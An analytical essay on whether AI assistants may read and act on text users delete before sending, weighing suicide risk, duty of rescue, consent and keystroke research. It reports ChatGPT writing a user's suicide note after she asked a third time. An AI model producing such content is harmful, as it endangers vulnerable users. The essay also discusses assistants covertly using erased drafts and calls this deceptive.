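Teismann and colleagues also report that in some studies up to 48% of people who had attempted suicide said they acted less than ten minutes after deciding to. Small interruptions, such as a ringing phone or a few words from a stranger, can sometimes break the person's focus on death. A question from an assistant might do the same, but their evidence concerns people and chance events, not software.

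The evidence for ambivalence about dying is fairly consistent but not very strong. Most of it comes from survivors who later described their state of mind at the time, and Teismann and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to people who died. They also acknowledge that there is little high-quality research on the subject.

Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, interviewed 15 people who had attempted suicide within the previous three months. Thirteen described ambivalence before the attempt and seven during it, while three were disappointed to have survived. One man said he had never wanted to die and had meant to frighten his wife. The study illustrates the ambivalence model better than it tests it, because the team included Teismann and sorted the answers into categories taken from the model.

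Two other sources do not rely on survivors' memories. *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk* examined recordings of suicide attempts and found possible signs of ambivalence in 45 people, or 75%. But the researchers had to infer what people were thinking from behaviour such as hesitating. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* found that young people texting a helpline often wrote that they both wanted and did not want to die. They had already chosen to seek help, which someone who deletes a draft has not done.

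The research above concerns ambivalence about dying. A deletion is more directly a sign of whether the user wants help, which has been studied much less. In *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people*, Heinsch, Sampson and colleagues (2020) interviewed six people who had attempted suicide and had a history of depression and alcohol misuse. They mostly knew help was available but were reluctant to use it, partly because they expected to be judged or didn't want to be a burden. None had told anyone before an attempt. When asked about using a telephone helpline for suicidal thoughts, three said they were extremely likely to and two extremely unlikely. Interviews with six people can show that this ambivalence exists, but not how common it is.

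Some people also have good reasons to avoid particular kinds of help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that participants with a history of suicidal thoughts had a weaker preference than other participants for being given resources or an immediate human contact. One worried that going into hospital would leave their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, without care. A visit from the emergency services might cause what they feared.

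A user's first refusal of help is still a poor reason to drop the subject. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) call refusal an expected response, because people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused up to ten recommendations of outside help, then asked to talk about something else and moved on to medieval history. This change of subject is the study's closest equivalent to deleting text, although the user had already sent the disclosure.

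Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but the least persistent kept recommending it through an average of only 0.01 refusals, and the most persistent through 9.94. Chatbots recommended help again after the change of subject in 53.6% of conversations. They urged users to seek help in 8,818 replies after a refusal, but asked what was stopping them in only 173 of those. Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from suicide prevention courses for the general public, which teach people to ask about those obstacles. Nobody has tested whether this works when a chatbot does it, but an assistant trying to fulfil a duty to help should probably do more than repeat a phone number.

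### Sophie Rottenberg

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (MPR News, 2026), an August report by NPR, describes the kind of case that draws people to the duty-to-help view. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT, which was playing a therapist called Harry, about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist. Her family learned of this months later from a log nearly 1,800 pages long. ChatGPT had recommended the American crisis line, 988. It had twice refused to write her suicide note, but wrote it when she asked a third time.

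Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later wrote about the death. In a CrisisTalk interview, the host recalled that Reiley had asked whether ChatGPT should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could intervene.

Rottenberg sent these messages, so the case supports acting on withdrawn text only by analogy. The analogy is good in one respect, because the software had information that no person had, and nobody else could act if it did not. The same may be true for a user in case A.

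But Rottenberg had told ChatGPT directly that she was in danger, so access to her deleted drafts would probably have added little. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, criticised ChatGPT's responses, including its failure to explore why Rottenberg did not want to confide in her therapist. The case is a stronger argument for improving responses to sent messages than for giving assistants access to deleted drafts.

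Rottenberg's case also shows a difficulty with relying on the terms a user sets. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* reports that she used a prompt telling ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature that lets users name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if its reviewers find a serious safety concern. Someone who has asked for secrecy may well leave it off. But if Rottenberg had expected ChatGPT to report her, she might have told it nothing. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have revealed more to the people around her.

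### Acting on danger and looking for it

A duty to act on danger that people have seen doesn't require them to search for it. Someone who hears a splash should go and look, but nobody has to patrol every pond. So if a company's chatbot keeps drafts on the user's device, the company doesn't fail in a duty of rescue when it misses a suicidal sentence in one of them.

A critic could object that this rewards companies for choosing not to know about harm. Lange takes this objection seriously and argues that developers have an "obligation to know". In Lange's view, a developer that could detect a pattern of harm but fails to do so breaches its duty of care, whether or not the harm was preventable. But Lange accepts that a design chosen to protect privacy legitimately limits what the developer has to find out. The duty rules out designs chosen to keep the developer from learning what it should know.

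Keeping drafts on the device is a legitimate design because it matches what users expect. Lange is also mainly concerned with harms that build up over weeks or months, such as dependence or delusional thinking. A developer can find these by monitoring its users as a group, which is very different from reading one person's erased sentence. He notes that monitoring gives developers power over users, and he does not settle how to balance the duty of care against privacy.

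Autocomplete is a harder case because the company's servers may receive the sentence without any system checking it for danger. If the servers complete the phrase and discard the text at once, it seems fair to say the company hasn't meaningfully seen the danger. A company that analyses drafts to improve its answers or sell advertising has a much weaker excuse for ignoring one that sounds suicidal.

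### A duty owed to hundreds of millions of people

Most people will never come across a drowning child, but a large AI company comes across people in danger all the time. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculated that this is over 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

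Whether this makes the duty too demanding depends on the response. An automated question costs the company almost nothing, however many people receive it. If trained staff spent 15 minutes reviewing each of 1.35 million cases a week, the company would need about 8,400 people working 40 hours a week. That would be expensive, though not obviously impossible for one of the largest companies in the industry. Sending emergency services to even a small share of those users would place a heavy burden on the public.

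Harm to users is a better objection. If an assistant wrongly questioned one in a thousand of those 900 million people about a deleted draft each week, it would make 900,000 such mistakes a week. A passer-by who checks on the wrong person embarrasses one stranger, but a company that did so at this scale would teach all its users that it reads what they erase, and those who use a message box to think would lose some of their freedom to do so. Singer's principle can take this loss into account, but the case for responding to abandoned drafts then looks much weaker than the pond example suggests. The objection has less force for sent messages, because users already know that the assistant received them.

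### What the view recommends in the three cases

In case A, the assistant should help with the letter and ask what the user meant by "here", or whether they are safe. The evidence is too ambiguous to justify contacting anyone else. If the user says the sentence was about the job, the assistant should accept that unless something else suggests danger.

Case B closely resembles Mill's bridge. The user may not know that the two drugs interact, and the assistant can tell them in one sentence. The user then decides what to do, and alerting their doctor would go well beyond what soft paternalism allows. Unlike the non-use view, the duty-to-help view also covers a drug that no general answer would mention. The assistant would then have to say it was relying on the first version of the question, which could be awkward but is better than letting someone take a dangerous combination.

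The danger in case C is serious, but if the partner reads the phone, a careless response could increase it. The assistant should find a safe way to raise the subject before it mentions the deleted message or a helpline. When the user asks for help planning a week in a remote cabin, the assistant could include advice that would suit any traveller, such as having their own transport and checking for a phone signal. This silent adjustment is hard to reconcile with respect for the user's freedom of thought, but a defender would say that keeping the user alive matters more than openness.

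If the message was "My partner hits our son", the arguments about paternalism no longer apply, because the person in danger is a child and not the user. The duty of rescue is strongest here, and some laws may add duties to warn or report. The assistant would still have to consider whether a clumsy intervention might make the partner more violent.

### Using drafts to understand ordinary requests

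A weaker claim is that withdrawn text could help an assistant understand what someone is asking, even when nobody is in danger. In *Draft-as-Context + Speculative Intent*, published on Google's forum for AI developers, Min (2026) argues that a person's final message leaves out useful information about how they arrived at it, such as rejected phrases, pauses, and changes of tone. Min proposes that an assistant use this information to interpret the message. It could also prepare for several possible requests while the user types, then choose between them when the user presses "send".

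The proposed feature would work only for users who switched it on, and would use the drafting history only for the current message. Afterwards it would delete the history without adding it to the chat or to the assistant's memory. Where possible, the user's device would convert the raw keystrokes into a few general signals, so the full draft would not have to leave the device.

These protections answer many of the privacy objections, but deleting the draft doesn't remove all its effects. If the draft influenced the reply, it can also influence later replies, because the reply stays in the chat.

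Min reports no experiment but suggests comparing a model that sees only final messages with one that also uses the drafting history and prepares answers early, using measures such as misunderstandings, corrections and delay. That comparison would not show which of the two additions had helped. Finding out whether deleted words are useful would require a third version that uses the drafting history but does not prepare answers early.

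The duty of rescue does not support this proposal, since a slightly better answer is not a rescue. The two ideas can even lead to opposite conclusions. Min would often treat a deleted phrase as an interpretation that the user has rejected, so in case A the assistant might become *more* confident that the user only wants to leave a job. The duty-to-help view treats the same phrase as something the user may have been afraid to say. Min lists better "safety calibration" among the possible benefits, but does not say what the assistant should do if a draft mentions suicide. A user who switched on the feature to get better answers may not have agreed to be asked about suicide.

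## The case for acting only by asking, or on terms the user has accepted

On the consent view, a user who turns on a feature for one purpose has not agreed to any other use of their drafts, however serious the deleted words look. The assistant may still ask the user and act according to the answer.

The best argument for this position is that people differ so much. Some users would be relieved if an assistant asked about a sentence they had erased, while others would never think aloud in a message box again. A single rule for everyone suits one group and harms the other. Users usually know which group they belong to, but the company can't tell from the text. Agreement also resolves much of what is wrong with reading drafts because, in Nissenbaum's terms, the words then flow with the user's permission. It also gives the company the authorisation that Lange says it needs before it changes an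 assistant for users' own good.

An assistant can ask about an abandoned draft only after reading it, so the user's answer comes too late to authorise the reading, though it can authorise what the assistant does next. A consistent defender of this position would therefore want the user's agreement before any draft leaves the device, and would treat asking as enough only for edited turns and retracted messages, which the user did send.

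### Agreements meant to survive a change of mind

Advance consent gets complicated when the person changes their mind. An agreement meant to stay binding even after that is called a *Ulysses contract*, after the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them.

The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes people who behave as if two selves took turns being in control. One sets the alarm clock and the other wants to stay in bed. He asks whose side we should take when someone asks us to frustrate their later wishes, then releases us from the promise when the time comes. Bystanders usually back the earlier self, such as the sober person who asked a friend to keep the car keys, but Schelling doubts that any calculation lies behind this. In a film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain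 Ahab down and cauterise his leg while he begs them to stop. Schelling first thought that Ahab's later gratitude would justify them, then wondered what it proved, since the people who approve of the burning aren't the ones in pain. He decided that he was simply taking sides. A user who accepts an assistant's terms while calm is also deciding for a later self who isn't there to object.

Psychiatrists and ethicists have worked out such terms in the most detail. In a *self-binding directive*, a patient asks in advance for treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a former electrician with bipolar disorder who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. P wants doctors to treat him against his will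 as soon as he shows his own early signs of illness, which include fast speech, irritability and "bible-bashing".

Gergel and Owen propose a cautious model. To sign a directive, a patient must have *capacity*, meaning the ability to make the treatment decision, and must choose freely, on the basis of past episodes and a clinician's recommendation. If the listed signs later appear, staff offer treatment and, if the patient refuses, assess whether the patient still has capacity. Only a patient who has lost it can be treated by force. Gergel and Owen contrast this with a Dutch directive that allowed six weeks' detention if a woman showed two of eight signs, among them buying presents and inviting people to dinner. People also do those things when they are well, just as they type gloomy sentences and erase them. For an assistant, a deleted sentence would likewise be a reason to ask, not proof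 of an emergency.

Many patients seem to want this option. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed comments from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder and found that 82% endorsed such directives and 12% rejected them. But the survey's response rate was only 5.6%, and its question opened with the statement that some people think the idea is good. Of those who rejected the directives, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was valid.

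Academic opinion is more divided. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles. The claim that these directives promote autonomy appeared in 76% of them, and the claim that they diminish it in 52%. Fifteen articles questioned whether a person's past wishes should take priority over their present ones. Another worry was expired consent, which applies well to software because people tick a box and forget it.

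These objections concern detention and forced medication. A user who asks an assistant to raise the subject of suicide gives up very little and doesn't need a clinician's approval. Such terms also apply only to the user who accepts them, so they don't determine what an assistant should do about a child in danger.

### Whether a deletion cancels the agreement

Suppose a user has agreed that an assistant may ask about suicidal messages, then sends one and deletes it. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.32.080 Revocation—Waiver* addresses a similar problem with mental health directives. A person with capacity can revoke a directive only in writing that makes the intention clear. If they merely refuse a treatment that the directive allows, they waive that provision and the directive stays in force. A person without capacity can revoke the directive only if they chose to keep that power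 when they made it.

By analogy, deleting one message does not cancel the user's agreement, because the deletion is not a statement about the agreement. It could still count as a waiver for that message, in which case the assistant would leave the message alone and apply the terms again to the next one.

Deleting a message is not a waiver if the user agreed to questions "even if I delete the message". *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines a self-binding directive as one that people cannot revoke in the circumstances it was written for. This agreement was written for deletion, so treating deletion as a waiver would make it worthless. The terms therefore need to mention deletion, and if they don't, the assistant should assume that the user meant to take the message back.

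An explicit "stop asking me about this" is different. Gergel and Owen would let anyone with capacity revoke at any time, but an assistant can't reliably assess capacity. Other writers would bind people more tightly. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* says such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. Standing and Lawlor (2019) defend this in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* by arguing that competence comes in degrees, so a person may pass the usual test and still be less competent than when they signed. They would make the restriction temporary and let the person cancel the contract later.

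If the assistant only asks, it should stop when the user tells it to. There is a better case for holding users to their terms if those terms let the assistant alert a friend, for instance by having a cancellation take effect after a day. Schelling notes that the law guards against impulsive decisions mostly by imposing delays.

### Trusted Contact

ChatGPT has had a limited version of such an agreement since 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works.

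1. An adult user nominates one other adult in the settings and ticks a consent box.
2. The contact receives an invitation and must accept it within a week. Until then the feature is inactive.
3. Automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk. The announcement refers to self-harm, and the help page to suicide.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first. If the user gets no such notice, OpenAI says, it will not send the conversation for human review or alert the contact.
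5. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It gives the general reason and encourages them to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

A defender of the consent view should like the notice in step 4 most, since the user learns about the possible alert before anyone else does. But this isn't a Ulysses contract, because the user can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the contact then receives a short notice of the removal. The removal notice could prompt a worried phone call, which might help, but it could also frighten a user who nominated a partner and has since become afraid of them.

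OpenAI does not say in its announcement or the two help pages whether deleting or editing a message stops the review. Either rule could be fair if users knew it when they ticked the box. OpenAI also describes no way to call off a review after the notice appears. A user who doesn't know the rule may see the notice, quickly delete the message and wrongly think they have prevented the alert. OpenAI refers only to conversations, not abandoned drafts, so the feature would probably do nothing in case A.

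### People who never sign up

Terms that users accept in advance protect only the users who come across them. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that ChatGPT had never suggested setting up Trusted Contact to the journalist, Rhitu Chatterjee, or to several other users she checked with. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice chats, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company claimed "good adoption" but gave no figures.

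OpenAI could fix most of this by offering the feature when people create an account. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that offering it to all users before any emergency would be ideal. In focus groups, people who struggled with suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

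But those people already had support from others. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people who have never told anyone about suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up. She also said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Naming a contact means asking for attention they think they don't deserve.

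This objection is serious, but the consent view still allows an assistant to ask such users, and users can agree to things other than an alert to a contact. Someone who would never name a friend might accept a setting such as "check on me if I delete something worrying", because it involves nobody else. Nobody appears to have tested how many people would choose it.

### Prompts that leave the decision with the writer

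Software can also respond to a draft by showing it to the writer again. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week test of this on Twitter in early 2021. The experiment covered 219,052 users who had written an English reply that an algorithm rated as offensive. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to see a prompt when they pressed "Reply". The prompt showed them the reply and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

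Users sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revisions, only 37 made the reply less offensive, and three made it more offensive. Overall, people who saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than people who did not, and the total number of replies they sent did not change significantly.

The prompts also seemed to affect what people wrote later. By the end, 8,232 people in the prompted group had written five or more replies that qualified for a prompt, 12.9% fewer than the 9,450 in the other group. (The paper's discussion gives 20%, which does not match its own counts.) The immediate effect weakened with repetition, as users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at later ones.

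The experiment was large and randomised, so it is good evidence that a brief prompt can change what some people send while leaving the choice to them. It is much weaker evidence about distress. Twitter's prompt succeeded when people held back, but in case A the person has already held back and may need to say more. A prompt that made suicidal users delete more of what they wrote would count as a success by Twitter's measure and could be disastrous. The algorithm also had an easier task, since human raters agreed with it on 95% of the replies they labelled, and "I don't want to be here any more" is far more ambiguous than most insults.

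The two cases also differ in privacy. Twitter's users had offered their text for publication by pressing "Reply", and they could see at once that the software had checked it. An assistant that asks about an erased draft reveals that it was reading before the user offered anything. Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter at the time, did not study how users felt about the prompt or why they reacted as they did, but they suggest that someone defending themselves against abuse might find the prompt unjustified.

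### How much a question gives away

Even a blandly worded question can hint at what a user deleted if the assistant asks only some users. Say the assistant asks users who have deleted something alarming with probability *a*, and everyone else with probability *b*. For an onlooker who knows both probabilities, seeing the question multiplies the odds that the user deleted something alarming by *a*/*b*. If one user in 1,000 has done so, and *a* is 90% and *b* is 1%, the question raises the onlooker's estimate from 0.1% to about 8%. If *b* is 30%, the estimate rises only to about 0.3%, but 30% of other users get a question they didn't need.

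The easiest way to hide that deleted text prompted a question is to ask one that would make sense for any user. In case B, an assistant could ask anyone who wants to take ibuprofen what other medicines they take, as a pharmacist might. The user can then choose whether to mention lithium, and the assistant doesn't need the first version of the user's question. Case C is harder, because almost any question about home could alert a partner who reads the phone. Terms agreed in advance would help if they let the user choose a safe way to be approached, such as a code word or a separate password-protected chat.

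For case A, the replies below run from discreet to explicit. Each would follow the finished resignation letter. The most discreet is a general check-in:

> Leaving a job can be hard, whatever the reason. How are you feeling about it?

On its face, the question reveals nothing, since it would suit anyone who is resigning. But a suicidal user can easily brush it off by answering "fine" and leave without learning that the assistant was ready to talk about suicide.

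A second version admits to the reading but leaves out the words:

> You've allowed me to see text you delete, and something you removed made me want to check that you're safe. We don't have to talk about it.

The user knows why the assistant is asking and can correct a misunderstanding. Anyone looking over the user's shoulder also learns why, and may want to know what the user removed. The opening clause has to be true, so in a product whose users never agreed to this, the assistant would have to say "This app lets me see text you delete", which many people would find more alarming than the question.

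The most explicit reply quotes the line:

> You typed "I don't want to be here any more" and deleted it. Did you mean the job, or are you thinking about suicide?

The user can settle the ambiguity with a one-word answer, and the assistant asks about suicide directly, as the American 988 Lifeline requires its counsellors to do. But asking also puts the deleted sentence into the chat, where a partner or employer could find it and where it can influence later replies. A user who was writing about their job might feel spied on, and someone who deleted the sentence out of shame has to see it again.

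An assistant can ask directly about suicide without quoting the draft. It could say, "Some people who want to leave a job are also having thoughts of suicide. Is that true for you?" This keeps the deleted words out of the chat, but it also hides the reason for asking.

### Whether a vague check-in is deceptive

Companies already use general check-ins. OpenAI says its products may show "Just checking in" or "Help is available" when its systems detect content that may relate to mental health. If that content is a message the user sent, little is hidden from the user. A check-in prompted by an erased draft is more troubling, because the user sees a friendly question about a resignation letter and doesn't know that it was prompted by a deleted sentence they thought nobody had read.

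Keeping quiet about a reason isn't always deceptive. If a neighbour hears crying through the wall and asks the next day how things are going, most people would call that tactful. The neighbour would be lying if they claimed to be asking everyone in the building, or denied having heard anything. Similarly, an assistant can ask a user who is resigning "How are you feeling about it?" without giving a false reason, but it can't say "I ask everyone who resigns" unless that is true. If the user asks what prompted the question, the assistant has to mention the deleted text.

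The comparison makes the assistant look better than it should in one respect, because everyone knows that sound carries through walls, but many users don't know that a page can transmit a draft. According to NPR's August report on Sophie Rottenberg, OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for "indirect cues" of risk, but few people would guess that the cues might include words they had erased. A vague question leaves users believing that nobody reads what they delete, so they keep deleting sentences that the assistant still reads. The check-in also does badly on Shaheed's tests for manipulation, because the user didn't consent to the influence and couldn't be expected to notice it.

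The second sample reply is honest, and it brings up the user's safety more clearly than the vague one does. A defender of the vague reply might argue that saving a life justifies one evasive question, which would be a good argument if evasion were necessary, but the second reply avoids it. The second reply's main disadvantage is that it may startle people.

The vague check-in is therefore acceptable when the user has already agreed that the assistant may read deleted text. They can then work out why it might be asking, and the vagueness only protects their privacy from onlookers. Without that agreement, the assistant should tell the user, in its first question or earlier, that it has read the deleted text. A company reluctant to tell users this probably suspects they would not have agreed.

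## What a deletion reveals about the writer

The three views rest on different ideas of what a deletion means. Defenders of the non-use view take it as a decision not to say something. Defenders of the duty-to-help view suspect that the user may have been frightened or torn. On the consent view, the company can't tell which is true, so the user has to tell it. Research on social media, essay writing and smartphone typing mostly supports the assumption that the company can't tell. People delete text constantly, and the deleted words rarely show why.

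### Unposted text on Facebook

The largest study of unsent text, *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013), is more than ten years old. Das and Kramer studied "last-minute self-censorship", in which people type something and then don't share it. The research took place at Facebook and covered 3.9 million English-speaking users in the US and UK over 17 days in July 2012.

Code on Facebook's website monitored the boxes in which users wrote posts and comments. Text counted as self-censored if the user entered at least five characters and did not share it within ten minutes. The check ran on the user's device, which sent Facebook only a yes-or-no record that the user had entered something. Facebook could therefore measure how often people held back text without receiving the words.

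In those 17 days, 71% of users abandoned at least one post or comment. The 51% who abandoned a post did so 4.5 times on average. Users abandoned 33% of the posts they started and 13% of the comments.

The measure was loose. Someone who left a comment unfinished to answer the door and then forgot about it would count as a self-censor, and so would someone who spent 11 minutes writing a post and then published it. Das and Kramer admit that false positives probably inflated their figures.

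Das and Kramer conclude that whether Facebook users abandon a post depends a lot on the *perceived audience*, the people they imagine reading it. Users abandoned 34% of status updates, which any of their friends might read, but only 25% of posts on a particular friend's page. Posts to groups don't fit this pattern, since users abandoned 38% of them even though the readers are known. Das and Kramer suggest that people also hold back when few topics suit the place they are posting in. People who used Facebook's tools for choosing an audience mostly abandoned more, although the researchers had expected them to abandon less. All these results are correlations, so they don't show what caused users to abandon their posts.

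The study had only a yes-or-no record, so it could not examine motives directly. Das and Kramer describe a smaller diary study in which 18 Facebook users noted what they had thought about posting and why they didn't. The users wanted to avoid starting arguments, giving offence or boring people, or to protect the image they presented. Sometimes the technology was inconvenient. Most of these reasons concern what other people would think.

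Facebook's rates probably don't carry over to chatbots, because users don't need to worry about boring an assistant as they might with friends and relatives. But some users will imagine other readers, such as the company's staff, an employer, or the partner in case C who may read the phone. If they delete something because of such a reader, that doesn't show they wanted to keep it from the assistant.

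### Typing errors, wording and changes of mind

Most deletions are much smaller than an abandoned post. In *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave 128 adults a phone keyboard that recorded the type and time of each key press, but not the content, during up to four weeks of ordinary use. On an average day, 16.1% of key presses were backspaces. If each backspace removed one character and every other press added one, participants erased nearly a fifth of what they typed.

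Many of those deletions were surely typing errors. In *Tapping into truth*, Braund, Bal and colleagues (2025) asked 895 Australian adolescents to copy a passage on their phones as fast as they could for 30 seconds. About 8% of key presses were backspaces, and almost all of these must have corrected slips, because the adolescents weren't choosing their own words. The higher rate in daily life suggests that people also delete for other reasons, but we can't tell how often from this comparison, because the two groups differed in age and the adolescents were in a hurry.

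Writing researchers track these other deletions with S-notation. It numbers each interruption and puts insertions in curly brackets and deletions in round ones, so that a reader can reconstruct the order of events. In an example from *Realizing a New Research Agenda for Writing-to-Learn*, a writer types "It will probably be revised somewhat later" and then removes "probably" and "somewhat". The writer next types "Now I am" and replaces "I am" to get "Now it is finished". The first two deletions make a claim firmer and the third changes how a sentence begins, but none of them takes back the main idea.

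In another case from the same work, a student began an assignment with "I don't know anything about density", wrote much of the text, and then deleted that sentence just before adding a proper introduction. The sentence may well have been true when the student typed it and false by the time they deleted it. Something similar could happen in case A. *In their own words*, a set of case studies of adolescents' phone messages before they went into hospital, cites evidence that suicidal thoughts can fluctuate within a single day. A user might mean a despairing sentence while typing it, no longer mean it when deleting it, and mean it again that evening.

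Large changes are common too. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) found 5,352 revisions of at least 100 characters in 2,526 essays, counting both removed and added characters. According to the fitted curve, revisions of at least 200 characters would be about a quarter as common. An automatic method decided where each revision ended, and nobody had checked its decisions on these essays against human judgement. Even so, the deletion in case A, "I don't want to be here any more", has only 32 characters, so its size would not stand out.

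Software that sorts keystroke logs usually works from counts and pauses. *IRIS* (2026), a tool that shows writers the history of their documents, labels a long pause before a burst of text as planning and rapid typing as putting ideas into words. It labels a stretch of writing as reviewing if it contains more than three delete actions. This rule could give the same label to fixing a misspelt word and erasing a confession.

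*Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) warns that logs are often too fine-grained to connect with what a writer was thinking. To find that out, researchers can use *protocol analysis*, in which they ask writers to describe their thoughts while they work or after they finish.

### What language models read into deletions

A language model can read the deleted words themselves, which simple counts leave out. In the best-documented test, reported in *Can You See Me Think?*, Google's Gemini Flash model gave feedback on 52 student essays twice, once from the final text alone and once with keystroke logs and periodic snapshots as well. Its comments on quality mentioned revision for 12 of the 52 essays when it had the logs and snapshots, and for none when it had only the final text.

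That difference is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has only the finished essay has no revisions to mention, and the instructions for the second condition suggested considering bursts of rewriting and hesitation. The study also compared the model's scores, but the paper defines the difference between them in two opposite ways, so it is unclear whether the logs raised or lowered any score.

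The model sometimes treated deletions as signs of uncertainty. In one case it took repeated backspacing in an opening sentence as evidence of "initial uncertainty" and advised the student to plan more before writing. In another, a student had deleted the phrase "Once I was doing", and the feedback described uncertainty about how to structure the story, though the student may have thought of a better example. When the model had to comment specifically on the writing process, its feedback referred to uncertainty in 46 of 52 cases. The researchers' list of themes in the feedback also includes anxiety and second-guessing.

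The researchers checked a sample of these comments against the logs and found that the pauses and deletions had happened, so the model hadn't invented them. This doesn't show that the students felt uncertain, because nobody compared the comments with the students' own accounts.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, did ask the writers about feedback based on their logs. Of the 18 students who answered, 13 thought the system had understood at least some of their reasons for revising. But ten complained about its accuracy or fairness, for instance because it criticised mistakes they had already fixed. One said the system hadn't realised why they removed some sentences and "assumed I was avoiding complexity".

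The study was small, and the students knew the software was recording their essays. An assistant that reads a user's drafts would have less to go on, since a message to a chatbot is usually shorter than an essay and has no set topic. The complaint about corrected mistakes would also apply. A user who types something cruel, reconsiders and writes something kind has done what most people would hope for, and an assistant that responded to the first version would be holding a corrected mistake against them.

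People also read meaning into random deletions. For *Beyond Words* (2024), Zhou and Hu built a chatbot that appeared to delete and reword randomly chosen parts of its answers as it typed. In a small, preliminary experiment, users preferred this version to one that typed without editing, and called it "natural" and "thoughtful". Human reviewers who check an assistant's alarms could make the same mistake, especially if the software has already labeled the writer as hesitant.

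### Typing rhythm and mental health

Other researchers look for signs of illness in typing rhythm, which includes speed, pauses and how often a person presses backspace. Most of their studies don't record words. The findings on backspacing are weak, though the studies are sometimes cited as evidence that deletions reveal distress.

Liu and colleagues compared 101 people who had mood disorders with 27 who did not. Backspaces made up 16.5% of key presses in the first group and 14.5% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also sorted everyone into low, medium and high users of backspace. Depression ratings did not rise steadily with backspace use. The medium group had higher ratings than the low group, but the high group did not. The high group scored higher for mania, though it contained only nine people. The study excluded anyone with active suicidal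 thoughts.

Braund and colleagues found no link between backspacing and any of the nine depressive symptoms they tested. Their participants were copying someone else's text, which would hide any effect that depression has on choosing one's own words.

*Smartphone keyboard dynamics predict affect in suicidal ideation* (Knol, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study for case A. It followed psychiatric outpatients who had thought about suicide in the past month, with usable typing data from 55 people over 1,794 days. The researchers reduced the participants' daily reports to five components, such as well-being and irritability, and tried to predict each from eight features of phone use on the same day. They did not try to predict suicide attempts. The rate of backspacing predicted none of the five components. The only result that survived correction for testing so many combinations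 was that people reported less interest and motivation on days when they moved their phones less while typing.

Typing speed reveals somewhat more about the writer than backspacing does. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* (Short, An and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,072 people who had gone to an emergency department after an accident, assault or other trauma. Those who typed more slowly tended to have more pain, mental fatigue and intrusive memories, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation between people, which may be useful in research but is far too little to judge an individual by. Starting with 943 candidate measures would normally produce many chance findings, so the researchers tested the promising ones on a second half of the data.

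*Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of phone use and depression, 14 of which covered keystrokes. No single feature was consistently linked to depression in the same direction. Models that combined several keystroke features looked much better, with an *area under the curve* of 0.89 to 0.98 in three studies. This figure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with depression than to a randomly chosen one without it. Even a figure of 0.98 isn't enough to work out how many alarms would be wrong, since that also depends on where the company sets the threshold and how rare the condition is.

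### What the deleted words add

The words in a draft are better evidence about the writer than the way they were typed. "I don't want to be here any more" points to a possible danger that nobody could infer from 16 backspaces in 100 key presses. But research on teenagers' phones shows that the words are also easy to misread.

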